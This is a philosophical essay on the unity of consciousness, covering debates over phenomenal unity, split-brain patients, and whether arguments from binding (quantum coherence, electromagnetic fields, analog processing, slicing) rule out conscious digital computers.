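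The philosopher Michael Tye denies that experiences have experiences as parts. He thinks that a person has just one experience between waking up and losing consciousness. We can pick out stretches or aspects of it, but these are not themselves experiences, just as a clump of droplets inside a cloud is not itself a cloud. Bayne replies that experiences are events, and events often have parts of the same kind, as a battle may contain smaller battles. If someone has a headache in the morning and another at night, it is natural to count two headache experiences. Much of this dispute is about how to count experiences. *The Unity of Consciousness* points out that we could restate most theories of unity in terms of "experience-slices" and still have to ask what unifies the slices.

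Tye has another argument that doesn't depend on counting. If unity makes a difference to what experience is like, he reasons, we must experience the unity itself. But that experience would have to be unified with the rest by a further relation, which we would also have to experience, and so on without end. Bayne rejects the first step. Having two experiences together can differ from having them separately without an additional experience of their togetherness. In his words, unity is "a manner of experiencing". This seems to me a good answer, although it means we can't expect to find unity by looking for an extra ingredient.

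It is less clear that parthood explains anything. Barry Dainton takes the relation between unified experiences, which he calls co-consciousness, to be primitive, meaning that we can recognise it but not analyse it. Christopher Hill objects that we should not accept a primitive relation unless it explains more than its rivals do. Bayne's account is meant to be more fundamental than Dainton's, but Masrour, in *Unity, Mereology and Connectivity* (2014), asks why we should not say instead that experiences form a whole because they are unified. Bayne gives no general account of when experiences make up a larger one. Some philosophers think that any two things make up a further thing, in which case my smelling coffee and your hearing a trumpet do too. Bayne would have to add that the thing they make up is not an experience. But to know which collections are experiences, we seem to need to know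 already which experiences are unified.

I think this objection shows that parthood does not explain why experiences are unified. As a description, it may still be true that unified experiences are always parts of one experience.

Masrour proposes that experienced relations unify experiences. For example, I might hear a rumba as coming from behind the bartender I am looking at, and that experienced relation links what I hear to what I see. On his view, a set of experiences is unified because such links connect all of its members, either directly or through a chain. He considers someone who sees a red wall, feels sad and thinks that broccoli is healthy, with no experienced relation between any of these. Bayne seems committed to saying that the three experiences could still be unified, while Masrour has to deny this. Masrour argues that we can't settle the disagreement by asking whether such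 a case is conceivable, because the answer depends on what unity is.

Masrour faces a difficulty here too. His relations include relations in time, such as hearing a crash as one sees a plate hit the floor. If I can experience my sadness as simultaneous with the red wall, the two are linked after all, and it becomes hard to find any unified experiences that are not linked. But experiencing two things as simultaneous may already require experiencing them together.

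### Whether there is anything to explain

Other critics doubt that unity is a single thing. Hill reports that he cannot find an experience that encompasses all his others. He thinks that "unity" covers several relations that merely resemble one another, including joint access, shared attention and feature binding. Bayne replies that introspection does reveal an encompassing experience. According to *The Unity of Consciousness*, Hill's arguments target particular theories, and it is unclear how they could show that no general account is possible.

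A still more sceptical view is that unity has no phenomenology beyond that of objects and space. Seeing a red square next to a blue circle is different from seeing each on its own, because the scene has a spatial layout that neither shape has alone. But if I start to wonder what to have for dinner while looking at the shapes, then on this view I have no feeling that the thought and the shapes belong together. More is going on in my mind, and the unity of my consciousness as a whole is just access unity, which means that I can report and use all of it jointly.

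This would suit a functionalist well. Sperling's experiment is not a decisive objection to it, because the letters appear in one visual space and so have spatial unity even if the subject cannot report them all. A better test is whether there is something it is like to be melancholy while hearing a bird. When I try it, I am inclined to say there is, but a sceptic can reply that I have described two experiences and added the word "while".

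I doubt that introspection can settle this. Bayne thinks unity is a manner of experiencing, but we should expect to find no separate feeling of unity whether he is right or wrong. Masrour points out that introspection is also probably limited by working memory, so it may only ever show us that a few experiences are unified at a time, rather than the whole field.

### Wholes before parts

Atomists and holists can both accept that experiences have parts. Atomists think that the parts are conscious independently and that something then joins them, whereas holists such as Bayne think that they are conscious only within the whole. Bayne compares consciousness to a quilt, in which one can still pick out the individual squares.

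Bayne's main argument in *The Quilt of Consciousness* is that atomists need a mechanism to join the parts of experience, and that this mechanism should sometimes break down, leaving patients with scattered fragments of experience. He knows of no such syndrome. He adds that even if split-brain patients have two streams of consciousness, nobody thinks that a normal mind consists of two atoms, one in each hemisphere. The surgery would be like splitting a coconut with an axe rather than separating an orange into its segments. Bayne also notes that people typically wake up or lose consciousness as a whole, not one sense at a time.

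Atomists can point out that particular experiences depend on particular parts of the brain. Activity in the visual area MT, for instance, is closely tied to seeing motion. Bayne answers that such activity may determine what a person experiences without being enough to produce an experience. A slice of MT in a bottle would not produce an experience of motion, however much current ran through it. This reply removes a reason for atomism but does not establish holism. The absence of a known syndrome in which experience fragments isn't conclusive either, since a patient with such a syndrome might be unable to report it.

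If holism is true, whatever makes a person conscious also makes her experiences unified, so there is no second mechanism for phenomenal binding that neuroscientists could find. Revonsuo's question of how the brain unifies experience would then be much harder to separate from the question of how it produces experience.

### Split brains

The hardest cases for the unity thesis are patients whose surgeons have cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of about 200 million nerve fibres that connects the two hemispheres, to control severe epilepsy. Suppose an experimenter flashes the word TAXABLE so that TAX falls in the left half of such a patient's visual field and ABLE in the right half. When asked what the word is, the patient says "able", because the left hemisphere receives the right half of the field and usually controls speech. When asked to write the word with the left hand, the patient typically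 writes "tax", so access unity has apparently failed.

On the two-stream view, the patient has two separate streams of consciousness, one in each hemisphere. This explains the experiment well but makes it puzzling that the same patients behave almost normally outside the laboratory. The hemispheres also share some information, particularly about emotion, and patients rarely seem aware of any conflict between them.

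In 2003 Bayne and Chalmers suggested that the patient might have one unified experience that included both words, without having joint access to them. Bayne has since given up this view, and *The Unity of Consciousness* lists no current defenders. One of his reasons was that failures of access are the best behavioural evidence of disunity we have, and if they don't count, it is hard to see what would. This worry is less serious for Sperling's experiment, because some of his subjects say they saw all the letters, whereas neither half of the split-brain patient reports seeing both words.

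Bayne now defends a "switch" model, on which the patient has a single stream that moves between the hemispheres as they compete for attention. There is some evidence that one hemisphere can become unconscious when the other takes control. But like the two-stream view, the model has trouble with shared information and with the absence of noticed conflict, which Bayne considers the most serious challenge to it. Hill adds that competition for focal attention often occurs within a hemisphere. Attending to one spot on the left takes attention away from its surroundings but has little effect on the right half of the visual field.

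Both models treat the hemispheres as largely cut off from each other, but they disagree about whether the hemisphere that is losing the competition is still conscious. That depends a good deal on whether consciousness requires attention, which we can't learn from split-brain experiments alone. Bayne also supports the switch model by appealing to the unity thesis. He can do this if he has other grounds for the thesis, but then he can't also use the patients as evidence for it.

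Another possibility is partial unity. The patient might feel a single fear that is unified with seeing TAX and with seeing ABLE, although the two visual experiences are not unified with each other. This fits the mixture of separation and sharing better than either rival. Many philosophers distrust the idea because they can't imagine what partial unity would be like. Bayne shares their suspicion but concedes, in *Phenomenal Unity*, that being unable to imagine an experience doesn't show that it is impossible.

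Defenders of two streams can say instead that the patient has two fears, exactly alike. Bayne objects that one subject cannot have two experiences of exactly the same kind at the same time, but that follows from his way of individuating experiences, which defenders of two streams need not accept. The philosopher Elizabeth Schechter, who defends two streams, thinks that a split-brain patient is one person with two minds, each a subject of experience. If she is right, every subject might still have a unified consciousness. Bayne could not give this answer, because he counts subjects by counting organisms, and the patient is one organism.

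## Whether binding arguments rule out conscious digital computers

Several writers argue that digital computers cannot be conscious because nothing in them could produce a unified experience. The details vary, but the argument usually comes down to this:

1. Human experience is phenomenally unified.
2. A unified experience needs a physical basis that is itself one thing, and not merely a set of parts that work together.
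3. A digital computer is merely a set of parts that work together.
4. So a digital computer has no unified experience.

"Binding" must mean phenomenal binding throughout this argument. Premise 1 is about phenomenal unity, and premise 2 is about what could make it possible. Premise 3 is about a computer's hardware, not what it can represent. Someone who defends premise 3 by saying that computers cannot represent which colour belongs to which shape has switched to feature binding, which artificial networks can do.

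The conclusion follows from premises 2 and 3 alone, but premises 1 and 2 together imply that the human brain contains a physical basis of the required kind. Anyone who proposes a standard for being "one thing" therefore has to show that brains meet it. If brains don't meet it, the same reasoning would prove that people have no unified experience either.

The conclusion is also weaker than "computers are not conscious", since a computer might have many separate experiences. Ruling that out requires a further premise, such as the unity thesis.

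### Inferences from what machines can do

As Revonsuo warned, it is a mistake to infer experience from a machine's success at feature binding. It is also a mistake to infer a lack of experience from failure at such a task. In *Computing with electromagnetic fields rather than binary digits*, McFadden (2025) writes that conventional computers "process but do not bind information". Part of his evidence is that AI systems struggle to see what is wrong with the Penrose triangle, a drawing of an impossible object, and cannot work out how to free a rope from a bicycle's spokes. He thinks people solve such problems consciously, by grasping the situation as a whole.

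These are failures to represent how the parts of a thing are related. A patient with Balint's syndrome, who cannot say where an object is, has a similar failure and is plainly conscious. If a digital computer freed the rope, McFadden would have to call it conscious or give up the test, and he may not want to do either. The rope example comes from a 2018 essay by the AI researcher Gary Marcus, so it is a poor guide to what machines can do now.

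### Whether phenomenal binding does computational work

Andrés Gómez-Emilsson of the Qualia Research Institute argues that phenomenal binding helps the mind process information. In Qualia Computing's *Phenomenal Binding is incompatible with the Computational Theory of Mind*, he cites simultanagnosia, schizophrenia and large doses of ketamine as conditions in which binding fails and people have trouble with normally easy tasks. If the loss of phenomenal unity causes this trouble, then unity helps people do these tasks, and evolution may have favoured it for that reason.

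But it's not clear that any of these people have lost phenomenal unity. A patient with simultanagnosia sees one object at a time. Her experience contains less than usual, but nothing suggests that she sees the object in one experience and feels her chair in another. People with schizophrenia may have trouble connecting their thoughts or using context, but they may still experience those thoughts together. Likewise, someone on ketamine to whom the world seems to be in pieces may still experience the pieces together. Ketamine is also an anaesthetic with wide effects on the brain, so it's not surprising that it impairs thinking. The three cases are better evidence that people have lost some integration of content than that they have lost phenomenal unity.

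Gómez-Emilsson could reply that content becomes disconnected because phenomenal binding has failed. That is possible, but we would see the same evidence if the brain had only failed to combine the information. To distinguish the two explanations, we would have to find someone who had lost phenomenal unity while all the content remained jointly available for report and control, but that person would behave normally and say that her experience was unified.

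His proposed experiment has the same difficulty. He suggests replacing the corpus callosum with synthetic neurons that do the same job, to see whether the unity of consciousness breaks down. If the replacement did the same job, the patient would report the same things as before. If her reports changed, a functionalist would say the replacement had not done the same job.

### Twelve men and a sentence

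The premise that unity needs a single physical thing owes much of its appeal to an example in William James's *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). James imagines giving each of twelve men one word of a sentence. However closely the men stand together and however hard each thinks of his word, James writes, "nowhere will there be a consciousness of the whole sentence".

James was attacking the theory that minds are made of smaller bits of mind. His example is now a standard problem for panpsychists, who hold that experience, or some simple form of it, is a basic feature of matter. They have to explain how small experiences could make up a large one. Philosophers call this the combination problem.

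A functionalist can say that single logic gates, like single neurons, experience nothing, so there are no small experiences to combine. She would also not expect James's men to produce a joint experience, because they don't interact. If enough of them exchanged enough messages to carry out a brain's computations, this would be Ned Block's well-known example of a nation organised to work like a mind. Many people find it incredible that such a nation would be conscious, but the reason can no longer be that each member is thinking only of his own word.

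James thought that the "entire brain-process" was only the way a multitude of physical facts appears to an onlooker, not a single physical fact. If he was right, brains fail the standard too.

### Pearce's quantum conjecture

Vinding (2021), in *Mindless Intelligence and Smart Sentience*, interviews the philosopher David Pearce, who believes that physics describes only the structure of the world and that experience is its intrinsic nature. Suppose, Pearce says, that every 1 and 0 in a computer were a tiny "pixel" of experience. Running a program would not blend the pixels into a mind, however complex or fast the program was. He calls such a computer a "micro-experiential zombie" and says that a brain made of separate neurons exchanging signals would be one too.

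Since people do have unified experiences, Pearce looks for something in the brain that is physically one thing, and his candidate is quantum coherence. A system in a coherent superposition is in a combination of alternative states at once, and Pearce regards that combination as a single state rather than a collection. His proposal differs from the theory that quantum computation happens in microtubules, the tiny tubes that help give neurons their shape. *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective* describes the microtubule theory as conflicting with established neuroscience.

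The usual objection to Pearce's idea is that superpositions of neurons would lose their coherence to the surroundings within femtoseconds, at least a trillion times faster than thoughts and perceptions, which take tens or hundreds of milliseconds. Pearce knows this and asks for an experiment instead of a calculation. He proposes using interferometry, which detects superpositions by the interference they produce, and says the results could prove him wrong.

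It's less clear what result would prove Pearce right. Quantum mechanics already implies that very brief superpositions occur in warm matter, including computer chips, so finding some in the brain would not show that they are experiences. Experimenters would have to find that the superpositions' structure matched what the person was experiencing. Pearce also needs to explain why superpositions would form an orderly experience in a brain but not in a chip. He answers that a chip's bits must behave classically or the program would not run, but neurons also seem to behave classically when they fire. He suggests that a kind of natural selection among quantum states gives the brain's superpositions their order, but admits that he has not worked this out.

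Pearce calls all of this a conjecture. If the experiment went against him, he would lose his candidate for a physically unified brain state. If there were no other candidate, it would be natural to give up the premise that unity requires such a state.

### Electromagnetic fields

McFadden proposes another candidate, the brain's electromagnetic field. *Integrating information in the brain's EM field* (McFadden, 2020) argues that neurons and conventional computers integrate information only over time, whereas fields integrate it in space. *Carving Nature at Its Joints*, a comparison of his theory with its rivals, illustrates the point with a computer that forecasts the weather. The last logic gate outputs "rain", which depends on all the data, but the other gates operated earlier, so no physical thing contains all the information at once. In a field, the value at each place reflects many sources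 together.

The brain has such a field, and there is evidence that it matters. According to McFadden, changes of less than a millivolt across a neuron's membrane can affect its firing. *Fields or firings?* argues that magnetic stimulation, which applies a field from outside, changes consciousness, and that it probably would not if the brain's own fields had no effects. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because magnetic stimulation also makes neurons fire, and someone who thinks that consciousness depends only on firing would expect the same result.

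It is also doubtful that a field is one thing in the sense the argument needs. The value of a field at a point is a sum of contributions, and the sum does not show what each source contributed, just as adding the vectors for red, blue, square and circle does not show which colour goes with which shape. Measuring the field at many points would recover more, but the information would then be spread across many places again. Gómez-Emilsson also objects that classical systems have no "global state", because the effects of a change in one part take time to reach the others. This objection applies to electromagnetic fields too, because changes in them travel at the speed of light and so take some time to spread, however short.

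Computers have electromagnetic fields too. If having a field is enough, then a digital computer is not merely a set of parts, and premise 3 is false. McFadden can reply that the brain's field influences what its neurons do, while engineers design digital circuits so that stray fields don't affect how they run. He thinks hybrid computers that processed information in fields might be conscious. But on this reply the brain is special because of what its field does, and a functionalist will ask why nothing else could do the same thing.

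### Where an experience stops

Fields also seem to unify too much. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *Don't forget the boundary problem!*, point out that electromagnetic fields "extend out forever", though they weaken quickly. If a shared field unifies experiences, why don't two people sitting together have one experience between them?

They call this the boundary problem, a name they trace to the philosopher Gregg Rosenberg, and divide it into five questions: why experience has a sharp edge, why it does not belong to smaller units inside the brain, why it does not belong to larger units such as a choir singing in time, why it is private, and how one bounded experience seems to continue into the next.

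Gómez-Emilsson and Percy propose that field lines sometimes close on themselves and form pockets with definite boundaries, each with its own first-person perspective. There might be billions of these pockets, and most would vanish almost at once without any sense of lasting. But one at a time would take in activity from the brain's short-term memory, and the succession of these would make up a person's ongoing experience. They acknowledge that the proposal depends on fields solving the binding problem.

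Nobody has shown that the brain contains the right pockets. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest modelling the brain's fields, looking for closed structures, and then disrupting them with electromagnetic pulses. They predict that consciousness would briefly stop, and not just change in content. But the pulses would also disturb neurons, so this result alone would not favour the field explanation. And if every well-bounded pocket has a perspective, a pocket in a computer chip has one too. There would then be an experience in a digital computer, though it might have nothing to do with the program.

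Functionalists also have a boundary problem. Causal connections extend from the brain into the body and the world, and functionalists have to say which of them matter. They might say that the boundary encloses whatever is jointly available to one system of control. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy would reply that any cut-off is likely to be arbitrary, since connections come in degrees. This is a real difficulty, but it applies to brains as much as to computers.

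### Digital and analog

In *Panpsychism and AI Consciousness*, Arvan and Maley base their argument on how computers represent quantities. An analog device represents a larger quantity with more of something. A thermometer, for example, shows a higher temperature with a taller column of liquid. A digital device represents a quantity as a series of digits. In a machine that stored 828 in decimal, one part might be at eight volts, the next at two and the last at eight. The first and last parts have the same voltage, but the first stands for eight hundred and the last for eight.

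Neurons often work in an analog way. For example, cells in the inner ear fire faster as a sound gets louder, and we also experience the sound as louder. Arvan and Maley suppose that panpsychism is true and that simple experiences belong to basic physical quantities such as charge. A brain could then build a coherent experience by varying these quantities in step with the world, but a digital computer could do so only by chance, because its voltages do not rise and fall with what they represent. Its experience would otherwise be incoherent, like static on an old television.

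The argument needs evidence about basic physical quantities, but the evidence about brains concerns how neurons fire. A neuron that fires faster is doing more of something, but its electrons do not have more charge. Arvan and Maley acknowledge that they do not know how brains combine basic quantities into a coherent experience. They assume that panpsychism is true and infer, from the fact that our experience is coherent, that brains must do it somehow.

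Even if they are right, they have shown only that their computer's experience would bear no sensible relation to the world, not that computers lack phenomenal unity. A jumble of red and green flashes could still be a single experience.

Integrated Information Theory offers a standard that brains are more likely to meet. It ties consciousness to how far the causal structure of a physical system resists being divided into independent parts, and measures this with a quantity called Φ (phi). *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) describes three small networks that compute the same function but are wired differently. One has a high Φ, one has a lower Φ, and the third splits into smaller units. On this theory, a conventional computer has low Φ whatever program it runs, since everything passes through components such as a serial processor. But the low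 Φ is due to the wiring, and Arvan and Maley note that defenders of the theory allow that electronic hardware built more like a brain might be conscious.

### One computer or two

Campero and colleagues credit Nick Bostrom with another puzzle, which Percy and Gómez-Emilsson call the slicing problem. Suppose a computer uses water instead of electricity. A stream in a pipe stands for 1, an empty pipe stands for 0, and the streams meet at junctions that act as logic gates. The computer runs a program that, according to functionalism, produces an experience. Someone then slides a thin sheet lengthwise through every pipe and gate, dividing each stream into two halves that no longer mix. There are now two computers running the same program, with no more water than before, and the puzzle is how many experiences there are.

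A functionalist can say there are two experiences, because there are two independent runs of the program. This implies that inserting a sheet doubles the number of experiences and removing it halves the number again. That is odd, but cutting a bar magnet in half also produces two complete magnets from the same metal. The comparison isn't perfect, since each half is a weaker magnet, whereas each half of the computer would presumably have an experience as rich as the original.

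She then has to explain why there weren't two experiences all along, since the water on each side was already following the same pattern. Her best answer is that the sides were not independent. If someone had blocked one side of a pipe, water from the other side would have flowed in. But then, even if nobody ever blocks a pipe, the number of experiences depends on what would have happened if someone had. Some philosophers object that experience should depend only on what actually happens.

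Alternatively, she can say that there is only one experience, because there is only one program in one state. Then two computers on different continents could share an experience, and changing a single bit in one of them might create a second experience. If the second experience emerged gradually, there would be a stage with more than one experience but fewer than two. Bostrom argues that related set-ups would produce fractional numbers of experiences.

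If the sheet is only halfway in, there may be no definite answer. That is hard to accept about experiences, but the same question would arise for a brain if a surgeon cut its corpus callosum one fibre at a time.

The slicing puzzle is about how many experiences there are. Whether there are one or two, each might include the sight of a square and the hum of a projector together, so slicing does not show that a computer's experience would lack unity. It does show that functionalists need a principle for counting runs of a program, and that any such principle will have some strange consequences.

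### Functionalism and digital consciousness

Campero and colleagues classify 14 objections to digital consciousness without taking sides. They sort the objections by whether they concern a system's inputs and outputs, its algorithm or its physical make-up, and by three degrees of force. A first-degree objection counts against computational functionalism but leaves digital consciousness open. A second-degree objection would make digital consciousness unlikely or difficult in practice, and a third-degree objection would make it impossible.

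They place the objections from slicing and electromagnetic fields at the physical level and give them the third and highest degree of force. They give the same degree to the claim that consciousness needs analog processing, but place it at the level of the algorithm. They place quantum objections at the physical level, with the first or third degree depending on whether quantum computers count as digital. These ratings describe what an objection would establish if it succeeded, not how likely it is to succeed. Slicing gets the highest rating even though a functionalist can accept either count.

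Under this classification, Bayne and Chalmers's objection to functionalism, which rests on the necessity of unity, is first-degree. It counts against some accounts of what consciousness is, but it does not identify anything that brains have and computers lack.

Suppose instead that unity is contingent and depends on functional organisation. Human experiences might be unified because the brain makes their contents available together. A computer organised in the same way could then have unified experiences, though one organised differently might not. Bayne's later version of the thesis counts subjects by counting organisms, so it leaves open whether the experiences of something that is not an organism would be unified.

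Barry Dainton's view that unity is primitive does not rule out conscious digital computers either. A relation can be impossible to analyse and still depend on something else. Unity might hold whenever a system has the right organisation, even if unity cannot be defined in terms of that organisation.

David Chalmers takes a similar view of consciousness in general. He denies that experience is reducible to anything physical or computational, but Campero and colleagues note that he still allows the right computation to be sufficient for experience under a psychophysical law, which would connect physical systems with experiences much as laws of physics connect charges with forces. The law could be that any system with a certain organisation has one experience containing all the relevant contents. An opponent could propose a different law, under which only a coherent quantum state or a closed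 field has such an experience. We cannot tell which law is true by reflecting on the unity of experience, because human experience would be unified under either law.
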